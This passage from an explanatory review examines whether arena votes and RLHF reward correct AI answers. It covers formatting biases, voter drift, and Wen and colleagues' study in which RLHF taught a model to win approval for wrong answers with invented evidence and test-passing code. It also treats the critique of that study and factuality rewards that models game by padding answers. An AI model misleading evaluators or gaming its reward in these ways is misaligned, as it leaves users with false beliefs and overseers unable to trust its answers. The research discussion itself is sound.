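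Hou and colleagues did not check whether citations supported the claims, so they did not test SciArena's finding on that point. They also analyzed 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a set of research questions judged by annotators with PhDs. Diversity and count had effects in the same directions. Answers whose citations did not match their own reference lists, an error readers can spot without opening the cited papers, were less likely to win, by 10 points per standard deviation. Length had a large positive effect there (21 points), but all the comparisons were between the same two models, so the result may depend on how those two write.

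### Formatting and vocabulary in a French arena

The French government runs its own arena, Compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 decisive votes in French on 116 models. For each vote, they reconstructed the text on the screen at the time and measured its formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure.

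Bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning. In the model with all the features, a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, and the same advantage in vocabulary variety with 16.8% higher odds. If the chance of winning were otherwise even, these would correspond to win rates of about 53% and 54%. Zilinskas and colleagues measured variety as the number of different words divided by the total in a moving window of 50 words, so that long answers would not score lower just because of their length. This measure may partly reflect the technical terms that a specific, well-informed answer would contain.

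Greater length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning a vote. Headings and emojis had smaller positive associations, and lists had no significant one. Longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so the estimates depend on which other features are in the model. Bold text was associated with 27.0% higher odds by itself, 19.0% with the other formatting features included and 11.0% with all features included. The last two figures come from slightly different sets of votes, but the drop is about the same when both are estimated on the same votes.

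The link with bold text was 15.8% when people voted after a single exchange but only 3.1% when they voted after two or more, while the link with vocabulary hardly changed. Perhaps people rely less on visible structure once they have seen how each model handles a follow-up. That would be encouraging for interactive question answering, where follow-up questions are normal. But users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or read more carefully from the start. Only about 11% of the votes came after more than one exchange.

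Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Models that format heavily fell, including several from the French developer Mistral, while GPT-5.3 rose by 43 places. Many of the models are close in strength, so small changes in rating can produce large changes in rank. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting alone, the predicted winner changed in only 5.3% of the comparisons.

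Compar:IA's leaderboard adjusts for style by default. On July 27, 2026, switching the adjustment on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The belief that GPT-5.3 is the stronger model is not independent evidence that the adjustment works, although people who already held that belief will find the adjusted ranking more convincing.

Zilinskas and colleagues did a better check by comparing the raw and adjusted rankings with tests that do not depend on votes. The table gives the rank correlation between each version of the Compar:IA ranking and each test.

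| Test | Models compared | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (combines many tests) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
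| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with each of the seven tests, although every interval for the change includes zero. The consistent direction is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the same models appear in several rows. The full adjustment lowered the correlation on six tests and raised it on one, with only ten models to compare.

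Style adjustment therefore shows no sign of making this ranking a better measure of capability, and it may make it slightly worse. A plausible reason is that better models also use more formatting. Across the models, average use of bold text, lists and headings correlated at 0.60 with the raw rating. If that correlation partly reflects clearer and more complete answers, adjusting for formatting unfairly lowers the ratings of the models that give them. However, the comparison with the Epoch index leaves out the models that moved most on the public leaderboard, and the adjustment may have made their ratings more accurate.

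These tests are also only a rough guide to correctness in an arena, because a model can solve graduate-level physics problems and still give a French user the wrong tax return deadline. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings so readers can see how much a model's position depends on presentation.

### Voters who become harder to please

The voters can also change. Chen and colleagues tracked the verdicts on each pair of models over time, using 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used votes in which neither model had changed, because each either had been published by its developer as a fixed version or had public weights.

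For the same two models, the share of voters who said that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Yet in 2024, when people cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked one answer showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13).

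A change in who was voting can't fully explain this. Among voters seen over at least a month, identified by network address, individuals became harsher by 1.90 points a month. New visitors also started out harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge an answer against the other AI systems they have used, and that their standards rose as those systems improved. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Across the whole site, however, the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

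Harder questions could produce the same pattern. But the trend was still 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts with a single exchange, and it barely changed when Chen and colleagues controlled for topic and difficulty. The data contain no text, so they could not compare verdicts on identical prompts. They also couldn't tell whether voters came to demand more (valuation) or to notice more flaws (recognition). If voters had become much better at noticing errors, the stronger model would probably have won a larger share of the decisive votes. That share stayed flat, which is slight evidence that voters came to demand more.

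Ratings can shift even when voters' order of preference stays the same. Chen and colleagues count a tie or a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. In 2024, 63.5% of votes on these pairs were decisive, and where the two models' ratings clearly differed, the stronger one won 66.5% of the decisive votes. Its overall score is therefore 0.635 × 66.5 + 0.365 × 50, or 60.5%, which gives it a lead of 74 Elo points. If 14 percentage points of the vote moved from decisive to "both are bad", roughly the shift seen during 2024, its score would fall to 58.2% and its lead to 57 Elo points, so the models would appear closer together although neither had changed.

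For developers, the more practical danger is mistaking rising dissatisfaction for a fault in the product. Chen and colleagues propose keeping some unchanged models in the arena as a reference. When they estimated the monthly drift from other pairs and subtracted it, the average trend for eighteen frequently judged models fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

### What arenas measure that answer keys miss

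Arena votes measure small differences in correctness poorly, but arenas have advantages over tests with answer keys. People ask what they want to know. Only 19.3% of the prompts in Search Arena were factual lookups, and the rest asked for things such as recommendations, analysis or guidance. Prompts averaged 57 words, compared with 16 in SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used. In Search Arena, 22.4% of the conversations had more than one exchange. An answer key written in advance can't cover a request to plan a holiday around a child's allergies, or the follow-up questions.

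In public arenas, the person who votes also asked the question, so they know what they needed. Other people have to guess what the asker needed, and the answer writers in Cambazoglu and colleagues' study guessed poorly.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI model should behave, from a survey covering 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. But people had no agreed standard for truthfulness. Some asked for claims with sources, some for expert opinion and some for unpopular views. The variety of these requests matters more than the exact figure, because the replies were brief and the 49% depends on how the researchers interpreted them.

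That variety is a reason to ask users directly, but it also limits what we can learn from a vote. A person who wants sources and a person who wants unpopular views can both value truthfulness and still vote for opposite answers, and a ranking averages their votes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found that people often wanted one behavior by default and another on request, which they can't express through a single choice.

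Votes do respond to differences that plausibly involve correctness. The raw Compar:IA ranking had a correlation of about 0.7 with the Epoch index, so models that do well on independent tests also tend to win votes. Miroyan and colleagues entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Chatbot Arena both with and without web search, hiding the citations so that voters could not choose an answer for its links. Over 544 comparisons, the two versions did about equally well overall, but voters preferred the version with search on factual lookups (p = 0.012). Its answers contained more precise figures, dates and names, which may have been more accurate or only seemed so.

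Arena operators could measure how often voters choose the correct answer by taking a random sample of votes in which the two answers contradict each other on a fact, and paying specialists to establish which one is right. With 1,000 such votes, the share for the correct answer would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, enough to distinguish the 60% assumed in the example above from 50% or 70%.

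## A model trained on human votes

On a leaderboard, a vote for a wrong answer moves a model up slightly. Developers also train models on people's judgments, and a vote for a wrong answer then makes the model more likely to give similar answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers to a set of questions, and the developer uses their judgments to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge other answers. The model being trained then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model being trained to make high-scoring answers more likely.

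Reward models that learn from comparisons commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, as arena rankings do, but with a score s for each answer instead of a strength for each system. Training minimizes

loss = −log P(chosen answer wins) = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(s(chosen) − s(rejected)))]

If the answer people chose scores 2 points higher than the other, the formula gives their choice a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The formula doesn't include correctness, so the scores favor correct answers only to the extent that voters did.

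Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish true correctness from two quantities that can differ from it. Human judgment is what people conclude in the time they have, and the learned reward is the reward model's imitation of that judgment. Training directly raises only the learned reward. Wen and colleagues suspected that human judgment would rise with it without a matching rise in correctness, because a reward model that imitates people's judgments probably imitates their weaknesses too. If an authoritative tone gets a high score from the reward model, it may also persuade people.

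### Training on questions about long passages

To test this, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Of the four answer options for each question, they kept only the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it.

They first trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to imitate 531 example answers with arguments. They then applied RLHF to this model in two separate runs. In one run, the reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users. In the other, it was trained on 8,525 judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions, made by people who had no time limit.

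The judges in the experiment were 35 paid evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 and dropped those who did badly in a trial round, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. Evaluators received the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for an incorrect one. An evaluator counted as approving the model's answer if they were more than 50% confident in it, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved.

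| Measure | Reward from arena votes | Reward from task-specific judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | up 9.4 points | up 6.0 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| False positive rate | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |

Correctness barely changed in either run. Evaluators of the model trained on task-specific judgments were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing between two options.

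Approval and error rates together show where the extra approval went. Accepting one more answer always raises approval, but it raises the error rate only if the answer is wrong and lowers it if the answer is right. If correctness stays the same, then

extra wrong answers accepted = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2

extra right answers accepted = (change in approval − change in error rate) / 2

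With the reward from arena votes, evaluators accepted 8.4 more wrong answers and 1.0 more right ones per 100 outputs. With the task-specific reward, they accepted 10.8 more wrong answers and 4.8 fewer right ones. Overall approval rose in both runs, so a developer who tracked only approval would have recorded progress.

### What the before-and-after comparison isolates

The same evaluators judged both the initial and the trained model, so differences in skill between two groups can't explain the result. They didn't know which model had written an argument, and nobody judged the same question twice. Wen and colleagues also calculated the false positive rate only from questions that both models got wrong. Each question had two options, so both models must have chosen the same wrong answer, and only their arguments differed.

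Evaluators used the full three minutes for both models, so they didn't put less effort into judging the trained one. The error rate rose for 76% of evaluators with the arena reward and for 71% with the task-specific one (p = 0.003 in each case), which means the effect didn't come from a few gullible people.

In the model of a single choice, this is a fall in recognition, because evaluators earned more for being right and so had little reason to approve an answer they knew was wrong. Before training, arguments for wrong answers often had visible flaws, such as defending one option at first and the other by the end. After training, the model argued more consistently and invented better evidence. On a question about funding for open-access journals, it backed the wrong option with made-up figures, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

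In the most informative comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the model again, rewarding it only for correct answers instead of using a learned reward, and had people judge its answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the learned rewards, so further training alone doesn't explain the main result. Approval again failed to follow correctness, but this time people undervalued a model that had improved: their approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, the model had not been rewarded for explaining itself well, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure.

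### The time limit, the sample and the question asked

A passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,700 words. Reading all of it in three minutes would require over 1,200 words a minute, about five times what most adults manage, so evaluators could only skim or search for key phrases. Their error rate was already above 40% before the model's training. People with half an hour would surely catch more errors, and the effect of training might shrink, but ordinary users rarely spend that long checking an answer.

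Wen and colleagues ran a second experiment in which people could check answers more thoroughly. Ten students judged computer programs, with ten minutes for each and the chance to run their own tests. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem, which resembled what the students had tried in a pilot study. After this training, the students' false positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wrong programs from the initial model typically failed the first test a student wrote, while some from the trained model passed every test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so students relied more on tests. This experiment is further evidence that training against a weak check produces errors that get past similar checks, but the reward didn't come from human votes.

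In each comparison, Wen and colleagues drew 200 of the 250 questions in equal numbers from those both models got right and those both got wrong. They drew the other 50 from questions only one model got right, then reweighted the results to match the full set. The false positive rates are therefore based on about 100 questions. With one judgment per question, the difference between two rates would have a standard error of about 7 points, so the increases of 23.5 and 24.1 points are too large to attribute to chance.

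They may still overstate the effect on wrong answers in general, because questions that both models get wrong may be ones on which the wrong option is easy to defend. If half of all outputs were wrong, the 8.4 and 10.8 extra wrong answers accepted per 100 outputs would mean that the false positive rate across all wrong answers rose by about 17 and 22 points, which is still a large increase.

Evaluators judged the correctness of one argument at a time and never said which model they would rather use. The arena votes expressed preferences, but they were used only as training data. The study therefore shows that training on preferences can make wrong answers more convincing, but not how much people would prefer the trained model. They probably would prefer it, because its arguments are more coherent.

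### A critique and a partial replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-ran part of the experiment and found a more serious problem in its code. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage. It therefore could not check whether quotations were accurate or invented, and could reward arguments only for sounding convincing.

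The model also lacked information during training. The code cut each passage after roughly the first 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut and full passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the cut ones did not contain enough information to answer the question. In their reproduction of the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. When a model cannot find the answer and is rewarded for persuasion, training can teach it little except how to persuade.

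Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had it reason before answering. With a reward model trained on general preferences, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

This result greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF leaves correctness unchanged. Wen and colleagues presented their setup as standard practice, but developers normally try to give a model the document it has to answer questions about. The list of training inputs in their appendix doesn't include the passage, but they don't discuss what follows from that in the main text.

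Chandna and colleagues go too far, however, when they attribute the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing text. In a further run, they removed the text again but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the text clearly matters for learning to answer correctly. But the original pattern did not return, so the change of model or of instructions must have contributed to it. They did not test these two changes separately. They also studied only the reward based on general preferences, though the task-specific reward model lacked the text as well. In the programming experiment, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, a milder flaw.

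According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the limited information was part of the design, because people judging answers can't check long documents either. The team added that popular training software often truncates texts, and that they had neither instructed nor rewarded the model to deceive.

The reply is partly convincing about the reward model. Arena voters seldom open sources, so a reward that can't detect an invented quotation is plausible. But the evaluators in the experiment had the passage and the reward model did not, so it was a worse judge than the people it stood in for. The reply is less convincing about the model being trained, because a test of whether RLHF favors persuasion over truth has to give that model a fair chance of finding the truth.

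Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing their model's remaining errors would be. Suppose the evaluators' false positive rate rose as much as in the original study, from 46.7% to 70.2%. At 49% accuracy, evaluators would accept 0.51 × 46.7, or about 24, wrong answers per 100 outputs. At 72% accuracy, they would accept 0.28 × 70.2, or about 20. Users would have fewer false beliefs overall, although each remaining error would be harder to catch.

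In their critique, Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. The original study remains good evidence about what happens when neither the model nor its judge can consult the facts, but its percentages are a poor guide to RLHF in general, especially because they come from one small, now obsolete model.

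### Telling annotators to check the facts

The information a reward model gets depends partly on the instructions its human judges received. Arena voters choose whichever answer they like. Annotators for *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset for training reward models, rated each answer from 0 to 4 for qualities including helpfulness and correctness, and could tick a box if they had been unable to verify key information. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) published choices between pairs of these answers, with each annotator's reasons.

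Under the guidelines for choosing between answers, annotators judge first whether an answer follows the prompt's instructions, then its correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. They should search the internet when unsure about a fact. If only one answer is correct, they should rate it "much better", the strongest verdict. They should also prefer an answer that challenges a false assumption in the question, and one that expresses uncertainty when nobody can answer the question definitively. The participants who chose an answer known to be false over "I don't know" were not given such a rule.

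One example question is what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One answer is 8 pm and the other is 10 pm, but the correct time is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on the season. Under the guidelines, annotators should declare neither answer valid, and Wang and colleagues excluded such verdicts from the training data. In an arena, a visitor who didn't know the time difference might vote for the friendlier answer.

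These rules tie preference, correctness and overall quality together, so the three should nearly coincide. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with annotators' preference between them. The correctness scale in *HelpSteer2* also covers completeness, and an answer earns the top rating of 4 only if it contains every necessary detail and carries out the whole task. Such an answer can hardly be unhelpful. The mathematicians who rated chatbot replies could call vague advice correct but useless, but this scale leaves much less room for that.

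Annotators' stated reasons fit the guidelines. A language model that classified the explanations found that 61.4% discussed correctness or completeness, 5.9% discussed stylistic qualities such as friendliness, and 1.4% discussed agreement with the user. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidance worked. Yet 63.7% of explanations mentioned how informative an answer was and only 16.0% how truthful it was, so completeness may account for much of the 61.4%. People who have just read a list of priorities will also tend to cite those priorities, whatever influenced their choices.

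Selection also partly explains the high consistency of the final data. Annotators' original preferences had an agreement score of only 0.489, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar verdicts for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those differed widely, and left out another 22% with no clear preference. Agreement then reached 0.878. Some of the discarded pairs may have been the ones whose facts were hardest to check.

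No group judged the same pairs without instructions, so the data can't show how much the guidelines changed people's choices. The results do show that preference data can reflect correctness. Wang and colleagues' best reward model picked the correct answer 98.1% of the time in a benchmark category that pairs right and wrong answers to mathematics and programming problems. But such problems contain everything needed to check an answer, unlike a question about a missing passage, and the 70-billion-parameter model the researchers started from had already learned a good deal of mathematics.

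When Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot against this reward, its score on Arena Hard, which GPT-4 Turbo judges, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. Its answers on another test grew 27% longer, from 1,729 to 2,200 characters, although the guidelines penalize unnecessary length. They argue that the extra text is meaningful because the chatbot also improved on a test that adjusts for length. All these scores measure the preferences of a language model instead of a human voter, so they don't establish that the chatbot made fewer factual errors.

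### Adding factuality to the reward

Developers can also check answers automatically and reward the model when they pass. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) combines the score from a reward model trained on human preferences with checks on the facts in the answer and on explicit constraints in the prompt, such as a length limit. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes factuality the main goal, and uses a preference reward model to keep answers readable and a penalty to discourage excessive length.

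*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) spells out its combination as a formula. For an answer in the required format with T claims, of which F are factual,

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third is a proxy for preference. For the third, a language model compares the new answer with one that the original model wrote before training, so an answer that is more factual but less helpful can lose this part of the reward.

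Under this formula, an answer with 9 factual claims out of 10 scores 9/11, or 0.82, on the first term. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises this to 19/21, or 0.90, and increases the second term by 0.69λ. Padding therefore raises the total score unless it turns a win in the comparison into a loss and μ is greater than about 0.09 + 0.69λ. An answer with no claims scores zero on the first two terms, as does one whose claims are all false. Unless the comparison favors it, an answer of "I don't know" therefore scores no better than a false one, as on the right-or-wrong benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

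Padding does occur in practice. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) re-tested several such methods and found that, for every method that answers at length, about two-fifths of the long answers contained true but irrelevant claims. One of the methods, FactGRPO, includes both factuality and relevance in its reward, but the factuality term dominates, and the reward rises with the number of irrelevant claims. Other methods had different faults. The KnowRL reward checks facts by looking up Wikipedia pages by title, which fails for free-form questions because they have no title. The FAITH reward gives higher scores to shorter answers.

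When the same study scored each method's answers with the other methods' rewards, the rewards disagreed with one another and with the benchmarks. A factuality reward is thus another learned or automatic proxy for correctness, and a model can learn to exploit its flaws just as it can learn to exploit flaws in human judgment. Padding answers with true statements to raise a factuality score wastes the reader's time, whereas inventing convincing evidence to win human approval leaves the reader believing something false.

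Models also produce the preference part of these combined rewards. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* uses a language model to compare the answers, and the other two methods use reward models. A higher preference score doesn't establish that people would like the answers more or recognize the remaining errors more easily. Wen and colleagues' test of the false positive rate, with the passages restored, would directly measure whether people recognize those errors more easily.
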